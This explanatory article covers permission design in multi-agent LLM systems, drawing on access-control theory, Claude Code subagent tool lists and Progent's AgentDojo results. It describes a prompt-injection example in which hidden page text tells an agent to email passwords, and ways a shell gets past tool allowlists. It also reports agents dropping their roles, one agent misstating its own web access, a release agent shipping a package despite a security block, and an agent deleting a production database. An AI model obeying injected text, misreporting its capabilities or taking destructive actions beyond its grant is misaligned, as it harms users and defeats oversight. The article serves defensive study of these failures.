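# Role-based permissions in multi-agent LLM systems: tools, messages, creating agents and halting

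## What agents, tools and roles are, and the four permissions a role can carry

A multi-agent LLM system is a program in which several AI agents, each running on a large language model (LLM), divide a task among themselves and exchange messages about it. Designers usually give each agent a role, which is a named job such as researcher, programmer or reviewer. A role can carry instructions, permissions or both. The permissions fall into four kinds: which tools the agent may use, which agents it may message, which agents it may create, and what it may halt, from one subordinate to the whole program. *Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Talebirad and Nadiri, 2023) combined all four in one formal model of LLM agents. Computer scientists had worked out most of the underlying theory decades earlier, for ordinary programs and human users.

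### Agents, harnesses and tools

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it can write "your flight is booked" when nobody has booked anything. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, illustrates this with a flight-booking agent and defines the outcome only as whether a reservation exists in the database. The model needs other software to create that reservation.

That software is the harness, an ordinary program that passes input to the model, carries out the model's requests and returns the results. An agent is a language model that a harness runs in a loop of reading input, choosing an action, seeing what happened and choosing again. Definitions differ on whether the agent includes the harness. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* includes in the agent everything around the model that lets it act. For questions of permission, it helps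 to distinguish the model from the harness, because the model makes the requests and the harness can refuse them.

A tool is a function that an agent can call, such as web search or a shell (a program that runs typed commands). The 2023 literature often uses "plugin" for the same thing.

In each turn of the loop, the harness assembles the model's input from the agent's instructions, a description of each available tool and the record of the work so far. The model then produces text. To search the web, for example, it writes the name of the search tool and the search terms in a format the harness can recognise. The harness runs the search, adds the results to the record and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model's output contains no further tool request, or when the harness reaches a limit on time, cost or number of turns.

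In this sequence, the model only produces a request and never accesses the search engine directly, so a harness can enforce a permission whatever reasoning led to the request. This is much of the reason harnesses have recently received attention. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) connects that attention with the move from single answers to long-running agents that plan, call tools and act across software environments.

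Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, is a finished product, a harness that lets a Claude model read and edit a programmer's files, run commands and start other agents. AutoGen is an open-source Microsoft framework that developers use to build their own applications from agents that converse with one another.

### Why designers split the work

Talebirad and Nadiri argue that specialised agents can together handle a wider range of inputs than one generalist. For example, they suggest that one agent with a memory and another with internet access could together catch invented facts. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) add in *MOC* that a team can break a large goal into smaller ones and explore several parts of a solution at the same time.

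There is some evidence that teams of agents answer questions better than a single agent. *Talk Structurally, Act Hierarchically* (Wang, Moriyama and colleagues, 2025) describes TalkHier, a system in which supervising agents direct other agents that write, evaluate and revise answers. It was tested on five subjects from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. Running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the team answered 88.38% correctly on average, against 70.07% for GPT-4o alone. Taking the majority answer from seven separate GPT-4o runs gave only 71.15%, so repetition alone does not explain the gain. But o1-preview, a single model that spends more computation on reasoning before it answers, scored nearly as well as the team, at 87.56%, and models have improved a great deal since.

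Security is another reason to split work among several agents, though benchmark scores don't measure it. A single agent with web search, a shell and an email account has access to all three at every step, even when it needs only one. With several agents, the designer can give each one different permissions and so limit what it can access.

### Prompt injection

Enforced permissions matter for LLM agents partly because of prompt injection, an attack with no close equivalent in ordinary software. In prompt injection, text in an agent's input, often from a web page or a message, makes the agent follow someone else's instructions. This works because the model receives both its instructions and its material as text. A developer can label a web page as outside material and train a model to ignore commands inside such material. Attacks then succeed less often, but neither measure guarantees that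 an attack will fail.

Suppose an agent is reading about a software library, and one web page contains instructions in white text on a white background for AI systems to collect any passwords in the project's files and email them to a certain address. Human visitors can't see the text, but the model receives it with the rest of the page. If the injection succeeds, the model's next output is a well-formed request to open the files. The harness usually can't tell from the request alone what caused it, but it can check whether the agent has permission to open files or send email, and those permissions don't depend on what the page contained.

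In a team, the agent that read the page may also copy the line into a report, so the next agent receives it from another agent rather than from the page.

### Three ideas from older computer security

The principle of least privilege holds that each part of a system should get only the permissions its job needs. Its classic statement is in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which applied it to every program and every user. Their main reason was that it limits the damage from an accident or error to what the faulty part's permissions allow. It also leaves investigators fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a permission. In one of their examples, an airline's human reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for people whose names he can supply, while the boarding agent can also print the full passenger list for his flights. The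 airline might withhold the list from the reservation desk so that a police request for it has to go to the right level of management. Saltzer and Schroeder paired least privilege with the rule that the system refuses access by default unless someone has granted it. If a designer forgets to grant a permission, the user complains and the mistake is found quickly, whereas a forgotten prohibition can go unnoticed for years.

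An access matrix records which actions each party may take on each object. In *Protection*, Lampson (1971) assigned each row to a domain, a context in which a program runs with certain powers, and each column to an object to be protected, such as a file. The cell where they meet lists the permitted actions, such as "read" or "write". Lampson also treated domains as objects with their own columns, so a cell can record what one program may do to another. In his example, one domain has "control" over a second and may therefore remove entries from the second domain's row. Most LLM agent permissions fit this scheme directly. Web search and each agent get their own columns, and "message" and "halt" become possible entries in an agent's column. Creation fits less well because an agent that does not yet exist has no column.

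Lampson's paper also gives a reason to treat halting and messaging as separate permissions. He starts from a simpler system in which running programs share nothing and can only send each other messages. Each program is well protected because it alone controls how it responds to them. But this also means that a message asking a runaway program to stop works only if the program complies, and nobody can force it to do anything or destroy it. The runaway program can't damage the others, but it can keep wasting resources.

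Role-based access control puts a role between the individual and the permissions. Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992), in *Role-Based Access Controls*, defined a role as a set of transactions, each consisting of a program together with the data it works on. In their hospital, the doctor's role includes prescribing medicine, and the pharmacist's includes dispensing but not prescribing. An administrator assigns people to roles, and people cannot pass their permissions on at will: a doctor has no authority to hand prescribing over to a nurse. Anyone who executes a transaction must have an active role, must have authorisation for that role, and must stay within the role's transactions. Ferraiolo and Kuhn wrote the last of these conditions as

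exec(s, t) ⇒ t ∈ TA(AR(s))

where AR(s) is the active role of subject s and TA(r) is the set of transactions that role r allows. If s can execute t, then t belongs to the role's set. The arrow runs in one direction only, so the role is an upper bound and the system may impose further limits. A trainee supervisor, for example, can have the supervisor's role with some of its transactions switched off.

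Their bank example applies well to tools. A teller who enters a deposit and a supervisor who corrects one need the same read and write access to the same files, but each may run a different procedure. Likewise, an agent whose only tool posts deposits has a narrower permission than an agent that can write to the deposit file.

### The model of Talebirad and Nadiri

Talebirad and Nadiri describe a multi-agent system as a graph G(V, E), a set of points with lines between them. The points V are the agents and the plugins. The lines E, or edges, are the channels that connect agents to plugins and to one another. Each agent is a tuple, or ordered list, of five items (L, R, S, C, H):

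- L is the language model and its settings. A designer might choose GPT-4 for difficult reasoning and the faster GPT-3.5-turbo for quick jobs.
- R is the role, meaning the tasks for which the agent is responsible.
- S is the state: what the agent knows so far and what it is currently working towards.
- C is true if the agent may create new agents and false if it may not.
- H is the set of agents that this agent may halt.

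Each plugin is a tuple (F, C, U). F is the set of things the plugin can do. C is the plugin's configuration, such as the key for an outside service, and differs from the C of an agent. U is the set of usage constraints, such as limits on computing resources or on the type of input. A message travels along an edge between two agents and has three parts: its content, the action that goes with it (a task assignment, a report, a request) and data such as the time and the sender. Agents can also exchange information through a plugin, such as a shared database or message board.

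So two of the four permissions are items in the agent's tuple, and the other two lie in the graph. An agent may use a tool if an edge joins it to that plugin, and may message another agent if an edge joins the two. Creating and halting have their own entries, C and H. (New agents receive a subset of their creator's properties and connections, and halting works by a signal to the agent that is to stop.)

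A designer can set some of the four permissions much more precisely than others. H lists the particular agents that an agent may halt, but C is a single yes or no on whether it may create agents and can't specify how many or what kind. The usage constraints in U belong to the plugin, not the edge, so they are the same for every agent connected to that plugin. If one agent should only read files and another should also write them, the designer needs two plugins. H also has no entry for the program as a whole, so an agent could have the right to halt every other agent and still have no defined way to end the run.

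A larger difference from role-based access control is that roles in this model don't determine permissions. In Ferraiolo and Kuhn's model, a role determines permissions through the function TA. The 2023 tuple lists R alongside C and H but doesn't define any relation between them. Two agents with the same role can therefore have different edges and different halting rights, and a designer can rewrite R without changing any permissions.

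Talebirad and Nadiri proposed a design and described case studies, but ran no experiments. They used their graph to describe three existing systems: Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, two early programs that let a model pursue a goal through a chain of self-set tasks, and Gorilla, a model that writes calls to outside software. In their account, Auto-GPT's main agent can create other agents and halt any of them. They also sketched a simulated courtroom and a software team. They named plugins and conversation partners for agents such as the judge and the software architect, but gave no values for C or H. The paper therefore provides terms for describing permissions, but no evidence that a system with these permissions is safer or works better than one without them.

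### What later models kept

Later formal models have tended to keep the graph but drop the powers of one agent over another. Guan and colleagues reduce an agent to a pair, (Role, Plugins). Their edges are directed, so an agent that can send messages to another cannot necessarily receive replies from it. The 2023 paper is unclear on this point. TalkHier uses four items, (Role, Plugins, Memory, Type), where Type marks the agent as a supervisor or an ordinary team member. Wang and colleagues describe role and plugins as standard in most related work. Neither model has a term for creating or halting agents.

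The omission makes sense because both papers study the accuracy of answers from a team whose membership is fixed. In Guan and colleagues' scheme, each agent responds once per round in a set order, so there is little to interrupt. TalkHier does give its supervisor some control over stopping, but this control is in the supervisor's instructions and not in the tuple that serves as the formal definition. The instructions tell the supervisor to output the word FINISH when the answer is ready and to choose which agent acts next, so an agent it never chooses never runs.

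### An earlier precedent: JADE

Agent platforms had explicit permissions for creating, killing and messaging agents long before language models could run in loops. JADE, the Java Agent Development Framework, is a platform for software agents in the older sense of programs that act with some independence on a user's behalf. At first it had no security model, and all agents had equal rights. In *Multi-User and Security Support for Multi-Agent Systems*, Poggi, Rimassa and Tomaiuolo designed a model that treated agents as resources to be protected and let nobody create anything with more rights than they had themselves.

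In *Security for a Multi-Agent System based on JADE*, Vila, Schuster and Riera (2007) describe JADE-S, the security add-on that followed, which they used for a classroom system at the University of Santiago de Compostela. Its Agent Permission covered both creating and killing an agent, and a separate Message Permission covered sending messages to other agents. Other permissions covered creating and killing a container, which is a group of agents running together, and the main container, with which the whole platform starts up. JADE-S thus already distinguished between stopping one agent, a group and the whole platform. It refused every action the policy file did not expressly allow, as Saltzer and Schroeder had recommended.

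Two features would fit LLM teams badly. First, rights given to a user passed automatically to all of that user's agents, but in an LLM system one person often owns every agent and wants them to have different rights. Second, the Message Permission was all or nothing. Vila and colleagues complain that an agent allowed to message the platform's directory of services could search it, but also add, change and delete entries. They had to build their own mediating layer to separate these actions.

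### A team of four agents

To illustrate the four permissions, suppose a company wants to fix a flaw in its software and tell its customers. A coordinator assigns the work, a researcher looks up reports of the flaw, a coder changes the program, and a publisher deploys the new version (puts it into service) and writes to the customers. The table is an access matrix with columns grouped by kind of permission.

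| Agent | Tools | May message | May create agents | May halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | none | researcher, coder, publisher | yes | researcher, coder, publisher, any agent it creates |
| Researcher | web search | coordinator, coder | no | none |
| Coder | files, shell | coordinator, publisher | no | none |
| Publisher | email, deploy | coordinator | no | none |

Each row is an agent's grant, the set of permissions it holds, which the harness records and enforces. The harness refuses any action not listed in the row. If the researcher reads a web page containing malicious instructions and then requests to send an email, the harness blocks the request because the researcher's row doesn't include sending email.

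The coordinator can exchange messages with each of the other three agents. The remaining channels are one-way. The researcher may write to the coder and the coder to the publisher, but a coder with a question for the researcher has to go through the coordinator. The split between coder and publisher follows a rule that Ferraiolo and Kuhn call separation of duties, under which, for example, the person who initiates a payment may not also authorise it. Here the coder writes the new version but has no deploy tool, and the publisher has the deploy tool but cannot access the files.

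None of the four agents may end the whole program; that is up to the person who started it. The coordinator can halt the other three, but it would keep running and could create replacements.

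## Whether a role is an instruction or an enforced limit

In the four-agent team above, the researcher can't send email because its row in the table doesn't include that tool. A designer might have tried to get the same result by giving all four agents the same tools and starting the researcher's input with "You are the researcher. You never send email." Developers call both of these a role, but the first is a grant that the harness checks at every request, while the second is text that works only by influencing what the model writes next.

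Frameworks often put instructions and enforced limits side by side. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes a typical worker in CrewAI, a framework for building teams of agents, as having a role, a backstory and a set of tools. The role and backstory are text for the model, and the tools are the only part the software can withhold.

### A test for telling them apart

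A limit is enforced if the harness would not carry out the forbidden action no matter what the model outputs, including the exact request that someone trying to break the rule would write. If any possible output would make the harness carry out the action, the limit is an instruction, however rarely the model produces that output.

One role often contains both instructions and enforced limits, so each limit has to be checked separately. For example, a coder agent might have no email tool but have a file tool that opens every folder, while its instructions put the billing folder off limits. The harness then prevents it from sending email, but it stays out of the billing folder only if the model follows its instructions.

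Hiding a tool from an agent enforces a limit only if the harness also refuses calls to that tool. A harness may leave the email tool out of the descriptions it gives the researcher agent and still execute a correctly worded call to it. The researcher would have to guess the tool's name or find it in another agent's message, which is unlikely but possible.

Watching an agent can't replace testing the restriction. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations. In one case, an agent reported that it had no web access because its browser tool was off, although it could have fetched pages with a shell script. Its reply made the restriction appear to work.

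### Who may talk to whom in an AutoGen notebook

An AutoGen example notebook has five agents in two teams. A1 leads A2 and A3, and B1 leads B2. A2 knows the value of x, A3 knows the value of y, and B2 has to find the product of x and y. All five agents receive an opening message saying that they may talk only to members of their own team, except that the two leaders may also talk to each other. An agent can propose the next speaker by writing "NEXT:" and a name.

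The code enforces the team rule only when the last message has no valid name after "NEXT:". It then picks the next speaker at random from the speaker's own team, plus the other leader if the speaker is a leader, and skips the two most recent speakers. If the message does contain a valid name, that agent gets the turn, and the code never checks which team it belongs to. In that case the team rule is only an instruction in the opening message, so if A2 ignores it and writes "NEXT: B2", B2 gets the turn.

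Every turn in the printed run follows the rule, probably because the code enforced it rather than because the agents obeyed it. B1 wrote its question straight after A1's name, so the code read the name and question together as the name of an agent that doesn't exist. Every later nomination had the same fault. The code then most likely chose the next speaker itself, from only those the rule permits. If the agents had put the name at the very end of their messages, the nominations would have counted, and compliance with the rule would have depended on the models.

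The right to end the conversation has the same weakness. Only B2's instructions mention writing the word TERMINATE, but the code accepts it from any agent. A2 could accidentally end the conversation with a message explaining that it is too early to write TERMINATE. A developer can enforce the speaking rule by putting the permitted transitions into code, which AutoGen also supports.

### How often agents break their roles

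Several later studies take their failure labels from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). In it, Cemri, Pan and colleagues examined 1,642 traces, or records of complete runs, from seven multi-agent systems and sorted the failures into 14 kinds. Human annotators applying the labels reached a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. OpenAI's o1 model then labelled the whole collection, and its agreement with the humans was 0.77.

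Disobeying the role made up 1.5% of the failures, premature termination 6.2%, and not knowing when to stop 12.4%. The 14 shares add up to 100%, so they are shares of recorded failures and don't show how often agents disobeyed their roles across all runs. The 1.5% also depends on how much the roles forbade, since an agent whose role forbids little has few ways to disobey it.

Some of the trouble with stopping is a matter of permissions. ChatDev imitates a software company whose agents talk in pairs, and either agent can end the conversation. Cemri and colleagues rewrote ChatDev's role prompts, partly so that only the superior agent would end it. The number of programming tasks ChatDev completed successfully rose from eight to eleven out of 32 (25.0% to 34.4%), a difference small enough to be due to chance.

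The paper's introduction calls the rule about superiors a change to the workflow, but in the published prompts the rule appears only as a sentence in the chief executive's role. A subordinate that ignored the text could presumably still end the conversation, so the rewrite changed the agents' instructions about ending it but probably not their permission to do so. A separate version did change the workflow by repeating the work in a loop until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that the reviews were satisfied or the loop reached a maximum number of rounds. It solved 13 tasks, or 40.6%.

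*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applied the same labels to 310 traces of an agent diagnosing faults in computer systems, running on Gemini-3-Flash, Kimi-K2 or GPT-OSS-120B. Each run had a single agent, so the results give no new figure for role disobedience. Both kinds of termination failure were strongly associated with failed runs, and Kimi-K2 often quit just before solving the problem or looped indefinitely. Sebin and colleagues advise putting termination and loop control outside the model. They report that in earlier experiments with the same labels, manual changes such as better prompts brought improvements of up to about 15.6%, while structural changes, such as adding a summarising agent or stricter software control of when a run ends, brought up to 53%.

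*Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), a study of single agents that operate phones, found no cases of an agent not knowing when to stop. It attributes this to an explicit "finish" action with a fixed effect in the harness, though its tasks were also short (50 steps or fewer). But rules for ending tasks accounted for 25.6% of the difficulties developers reported in Wang, Xu and colleagues' *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (2025), which drew on 8,710 online discussions.

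### The case for roles that are only text

Written roles are quick to change and can cover conduct that no list of tools captures, such as telling a reviewer to doubt unsupported claims. They also leave room for judgement. A coding agent told to stay out of the billing folder can still open it if the flaw turns out to be there, and explain why. Models often follow written roles, and where a breach would do little harm and be easy to notice, a designer may reasonably rely on the written role alone.

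Role text may do less for accuracy than designers hope. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) had agents debate exam questions, programming problems and similar tasks. They gave the same questions to teams that differed in one respect and compared the results. Explicit roles had no detectable effect on failures. Letting agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. The models were open-weight and many were small, and stronger models might make better use of a role.

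The main objection to relying on text to enforce a role is prompt injection, in which an attacker can keep trying new wordings to override it. Del Rosario and colleagues say that telling an agent to behave is a brittle way to contain it, and they recommend designing the system on the assumption that an attacker may take over the model.

Roles can also fail when nobody is attacking. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 2,500 conversations between agents and found that some agents abandoned their assigned role and began to mirror the other side, as if a buyer's agent had started arguing for the seller. The rate reached 70% for some combinations of model and subject, and was 32.8% in advanced reasoning models. Requiring structured responses reduced it to 9%. The harness contributes to the problem. *SPASM* (2026) found substantial echoing when software simply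 strung the messages together as one history, and less when it presented the history differently. Even a 9% rate would be far too high if the role were the only thing keeping an agent from making payments.

Instructions can also change as agents pass them on. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues found that agents frequently dropped, narrowed or widened limits, such as a price ceiling or a required approval, when they delegated tasks. The agents ran on 2026 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. The study establishes which failures occur but not their rates. In one software release, a security agent answered BLOCK because a package was malicious, and the release agent shipped it anyway. The security agent's job was to object, but its BLOCK was only a message and could not stop the release. The same experiments did enforce the right to end the task, because the tool for submitting the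 final result worked only for the lead agent.

A designer can sometimes turn part of a written role into a check. *Maat* (2026) describes software that uses fixed rules, outside the model, to compare agents' work with their declared role boundaries, but public tests of this check are still limited. If an action must not happen, the designer needs either a check like this or permissions that exclude it. Instructions can then guide the agent's choices within those limits.

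### A role as a ceiling, with narrower tools for each task

A fixed grant for a whole role is often too wide for the task at hand. Consider a financial agent that can look up market prices and execute trades. Its role needs both tools, but while it reads market news it needs only the first, and an injected instruction to sell would otherwise find the trading tool available. Del Rosario and colleagues therefore propose two layers. The role sets the most an agent may ever do, and each task allows only the tools it needs from within that set. In symbols,

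allowed(a, k) = P(r(a)) ∩ T(k)

where r(a) is the role of agent a, P gives the tools that a role permits, and T(k) is the list of tools for task k. The agent may use only tools that appear in both sets.

In one example, an agent with the role DataReader is assigned to extract customer feedback and has two tools, one for reading files and one for summarising text. If the plan mistakenly added an email tool, the harness would reject any attempt to use it, because the DataReader role doesn't permit sending messages.

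CrewAI, as they describe it in 2025, supplies only the lower layer. A tool list attached to a task replaces the agent's own list. This can narrow an agent's tools, but the rule itself doesn't stop it from widening them. A task that lists the email tool, for example, would give that tool to an agent that never had it. If the developer leaves the task's list undefined, the agent keeps all its tools, which is the reverse of Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of refusing by default.

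The proposal also depends on who assigns the roles. In Del Rosario and colleagues' design, a planning agent writes the plan and tags each agent with a role. If the planner could choose any role, it could get around the ceiling by tagging the DataReader as a publisher. The design reduces this risk by having the planner finish before the system reads any outside material, but a planner that revises the plan after a failed step may still see that material. Ferraiolo and Kuhn's older model prevents unauthorised role choices by requiring a subject to be authorised for a role before taking it on. Here the harness would hold a list of the roles each agent may take, and the planner could choose only from that list.

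### Permission by role and permission by attribute

Attribute-based access control allows or denies each request based on properties of the agent, the object and the circumstances. For example, a role-based rule might let the publisher send email, while an attribute-based rule might let an agent send email if the new version has passed its tests and the draft contains no text from the web. Under the attribute-based rule, the same agent's permission can change from moment to moment, which isn't possible with a fixed role. SEAGENT, an access-control system for LLM agents, uses attribute labels this way.

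Attributes also reduce the number of roles needed. A company with four kinds of agent, three customers whose data must stay apart, and separate test and live systems could need 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 roles if it used roles alone. If it adds two labels, one for the customer and one for the system, it can keep just four roles, one for each kind of agent.

Roles are easier to audit than attributes. An administrator can read one row of the table to find out what the publisher may do. With attributes, the administrator has to work out what the rules allow for every possible combination of labels, and one wrong label can open access even if no one has changed a rule.

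The harness also needs to assign the labels. If a model decides whether a draft is free of web text, instructions injected through a web page can make it label the draft incorrectly, and the harness will then apply the rule correctly to a false label. The harness can avoid this by recording which agents have received web pages and marking everything they write afterwards. This will also block some harmless drafts, because the harness can't distinguish which sentences came from the page.

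A designer can combine the two methods, using the role to limit which actions an agent can take and attributes to set further conditions on particular actions. The publisher's role would then include email, but the harness would still block it from sending a draft that carried the web label.

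## Permission to use a tool

The coder in the four-agent team has two tools, files and a shell. The entry "shell" in its row determines only whether the harness will run the shell commands the coder writes. It doesn't specify which commands are allowed, which accounts they can use, or which files or records they can read or change. A designer can limit each of these separately, and a limit on one often doesn't restrict the others.

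### Four levels of authorisation

A tool permission can have limits at four levels:

- Tool name: whether the agent may call the tool at all.
- Arguments: which values the agent may supply with a call, such as the path of a file or the recipient of an email.
- Credential: what an outside service will do for whoever presents the key, password or token that the tool uses. The service enforces this limit, and the harness may know nothing about it.
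- Data: which files or records a call may read or change, and where information from a given source may go.

Suppose the company wants to be sure the coder never deploys software or sees customers' details. For each level, the table lists one plausible limit and a way it could have no effect.

| Level | Limit on the coder | Why it may be empty |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name | It has no deploy tool | The shell can run the deployment script |
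| Arguments | The harness refuses shell commands containing the word "deploy" | A script with a different name can send the same request to the hosting company |
| Credential | Its own key for the hosting company only reads logs | Someone left the publisher's key in a project file |
| Data | It may open only the test database | The test database is a copy of the real one, customers included |

A limit prevents an effect only if it covers every way an agent could cause that effect. A designer can sometimes achieve this by limiting the machine a tool runs on, without restricting individual commands. If the coder's shell runs on a machine with no network connection, no saved keys and only a copy of the project, the coder can run any command and damage only the copy.

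The data level is the hardest to check, because the same call can be harmless or harmful depending on the data it carries. The publisher may use email and may write to customers, but it should not send a customer an email containing a password. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, by Costa, Köpf and colleagues, describes Fides, a system that labels data as an agent works. A confidentiality label records who may see the data, and an integrity label records whether its source is trustworthy. Fides uses these labels to allow or block actions. The mark on drafts containing web text, discussed above, is a simple integrity label.

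### Claude Code's tool lists

Claude Code controls access to tools mainly by name. Its users can define subagents, which are agents that another agent (the parent) creates to do part of its work. Each definition is a short file with a name, a description, instructions and, optionally, two lists of tools. The rules below come from Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* as of November 2026.

A subagent whose file has no tool lists inherits the main conversation's tools, with some exceptions. Claude Code withholds a few tools from nearly all subagents, such as the one for asking the user a question, and withholds more from those that run in the background, which is the default. A fork, which is a subagent that starts with a copy of its parent's conversation, gets exactly the parent's tools.

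The `tools` field is an allowlist, so the subagent gets only what it names. The `disallowedTools` field is a denylist. If a file has both, Claude Code applies the denylist first and then looks up the allowlist in what remains. In symbols,

granted = T ∩ (P \ D)

where P is the pool of tools the subagent could inherit, D is the denylist and T is the allowlist. With plain tool names, applying the lists in the opposite order would give the same result. What matters is that a tool on both lists is gone.

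Here is what five definitions would produce from a pool of Read, Write, Edit, WebSearch and Bash, which is Claude Code's shell tool.

| `tools` | `disallowedTools` | What the subagent gets |
|---|---|---|
| omitted | omitted | all five |
| Read, Bash | omitted | Read, Bash |
| omitted | Write, Edit | Read, WebSearch, Bash |
| Read, Bash | Bash | Read |
| omitted | `Bash(git push *)` | Read, Write, Edit, WebSearch |

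In the last row, putting `Bash(git push *)` on a subagent's denylist removes the whole shell, even though the pattern describes only commands that upload changes to a shared code repository. To block only the uploads, the user has to put the pattern among the deny rules in Claude Code's settings, where it applies to both the main conversation and the subagents. So these fields alone can't let one subagent upload from its shell while preventing another from doing so. That requires something like a hook, a piece of code that inspects a command before it runs.

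Losing the whole shell is at least the kind of mistake Saltzer and Schroeder preferred, because people notice it. A misspelt field name is worse, because Claude Code ignores fields it doesn't recognise and reports no error. A subagent with `disallowed_tools: Bash` in its file therefore keeps its shell, and the user can find out only from the debug log. If the user spells the field correctly but misspells every tool on an allowlist, Claude Code usually refuses to start the subagent.

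### The "safe-researcher" and its shell

Anthropic gives the example of a subagent called "safe-researcher", described as a research agent with restricted capabilities. Its allowlist has four tools: Read (which opens files), Grep and Glob (which search them), and Bash. Anthropic writes that this subagent can't edit or write files.

That is true of the Edit and Write tools, which the list leaves out, but not of the shell, which can create a file with a command as short as `echo done > notes.txt`. So by the earlier test, the list alone doesn't enforce a ban on writing. Claude Code might still ask the user to approve the command, a hook might reject it, or the operating system might give the shell read-only access to the files. But a user who copies the example without any such safeguard has a researcher agent that can overwrite the project's files.

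A second example, "no-writes", removes Write and Edit from the inherited tools. Here Anthropic does mention that the subagent keeps Bash, but the example still describes the subagent as having every available tool "except file writes".

A tool list can make an agent read-only. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a guide for developers who build their own applications on Claude Code, defines a code reviewer with only Read, Grep and Glob, none of which can change a file. The same example has a test runner with Bash, Read and Grep, because running tests takes a shell. The test runner can therefore write anywhere the shell can, although no tool on its list has "write" in its name.

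For a subagent like the test runner, it makes more sense to limit where the shell can do damage than to take it away. Claude Code can give a subagent its own temporary copy of the project and try to keep shell commands from reaching the original. A command fails if its working directory is in the original. Claude Code also checks the text of Bash commands and blocks those that point git, the version-control program, at the original. It also blocks a command if it can't tell from the text that any git the command runs will stay inside the copy, for example because the name of the program to run is determined only during execution.

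The refusals exist because a shell command is a small program, and no checker can work out in general what an arbitrary program will do. A checker that reads commands must therefore either refuse some harmless ones or let some harmful ones through. For instance, a rule that only matches text beginning with "git push" would miss a script that contains the same command.

### Rules about arguments: Progent

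Most tools are easier to check than a shell because they take few arguments, each with a fixed meaning. A payment tool, for example, takes a recipient and an amount, and software can check both against a rule. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces a language for writing such rules and a wrapper around the agent's tools that applies them.

A Progent rule has five parts: whether it allows or forbids, the name of the tool, conditions on the arguments, a fallback for blocked calls, and a priority. In one of their examples, a user asks a banking agent to send money to Apple, and the agent doesn't yet know the account number. It looks the number up with a tool that returns only trusted recipients. From then on, payments may go to that account and nowhere else. In Progent's notation the rule would look roughly like this:

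allow send_money when { recipient == Apple's account } fallback return "recipient not allowed" priority 1

When the agent requests a payment, Progent checks the rules for that tool in order of priority, with prohibitions before permissions at equal priority. The first rule whose conditions the call meets determines whether the call is allowed. If an injected instruction makes the agent try to pay somebody else, no rule matches, and Progent blocks the call by default. The fallback for a blocked call can end the run, ask the user, or send the model a message so that it can try something else.

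Progent's rules for a tool can differ from agent to agent, unlike the usage constraints in Talebirad and Nadiri's model. The coder's file tool could have a rule forbidding paths that begin with `billing/`, while another agent's file tool has none. That rule alone wouldn't block `src/../billing/rates.txt`, which leads to the same folder but begins differently. It also wouldn't stop the coder from opening the file through the shell.

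Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which assistants for banking, Slack messages, travel and office work carry out ordinary tasks while some of the material they read contains injected instructions. An attack succeeds if the agent does what the attacker wanted. These are the results from the first version of the paper, with GPT-4o as the agent:

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
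|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 53.4% | 41.2% |
| Tools chosen by name for each task | 66.0% | 61.7% | 8.4% |
| Progent | 76.3% | 61.2% | 2.2% |

In the middle row, a model picked the tools each task needed and the harness removed the rest, with no rules about arguments. That stopped most attacks but lowered ordinary task success by 13 percentage points, compared with 3 for Progent. Shi and colleagues attribute this to filtering by tool name alone, which either removes a tool the task turns out to need or leaves it open to any use. The averages hide some losses. Under attack, the banking assistant completed 79.2% of its tasks without Progent and 68.1% with it.

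In a later version of the paper, the attack success rate falls from 39.9% to 1.0%. The test excludes two attacks that steer the travel agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. Shi and colleagues consider these outside Progent's scope, and a rule about tool arguments could hardly catch them, since the user did ask the agent to book a hotel.

In the AgentDojo tests, a language model wrote most of the rules from the user's request before the agent had read any outside material, then revised them as the work went on. When GPT-4o wrote the rules, the revisions raised ordinary task success from 70.1% to 76.3% and lowered attack success from 3.8% to 2.2%. With Llama 3.3, however, they raised attack success against the Slack assistant from zero to 35.2%. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that an attacker's text in a tool result may lead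 the model to loosen the rules when it revises them. It also notes that rules written by hand are prone to error.

The later version of Progent partly addresses this by using a solver, a program that checks logical formulas, to work out whether a proposed update would permit any call that the old rules blocked. Progent automatically applies updates that only narrow the rules and sends those that widen them for approval. Only 6% of updates widened the rules. The 1.0% figure comes from a setting that approved all of these automatically, to imitate a careless user. When a careful person reviewed them, no attack succeeded.

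These numbers may not fully carry over to real attackers. Shi and colleagues tried attacks aimed at the update step, and in the first version the worst of them raised overall attack success only to 4.0%. But when NIST, the US standards agency, tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that resisted known attacks well, attacks developed for that model succeeded far more often. Rules that a person has written and fixed in advance don't have this weakness, although they can still be wrong.

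Shi and colleagues also ran Progent on an AutoGen team with a coordinator and six specialists, where it stopped more than 95% of the attacks that otherwise succeeded. They applied one set of rules to the whole team because all the agents worked for the same user. Progent can also give each agent its own rules, but this experiment doesn't show what separate permissions for each role would add.

### A token for domain names that could delete a database

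In April 2026, the AI programming agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

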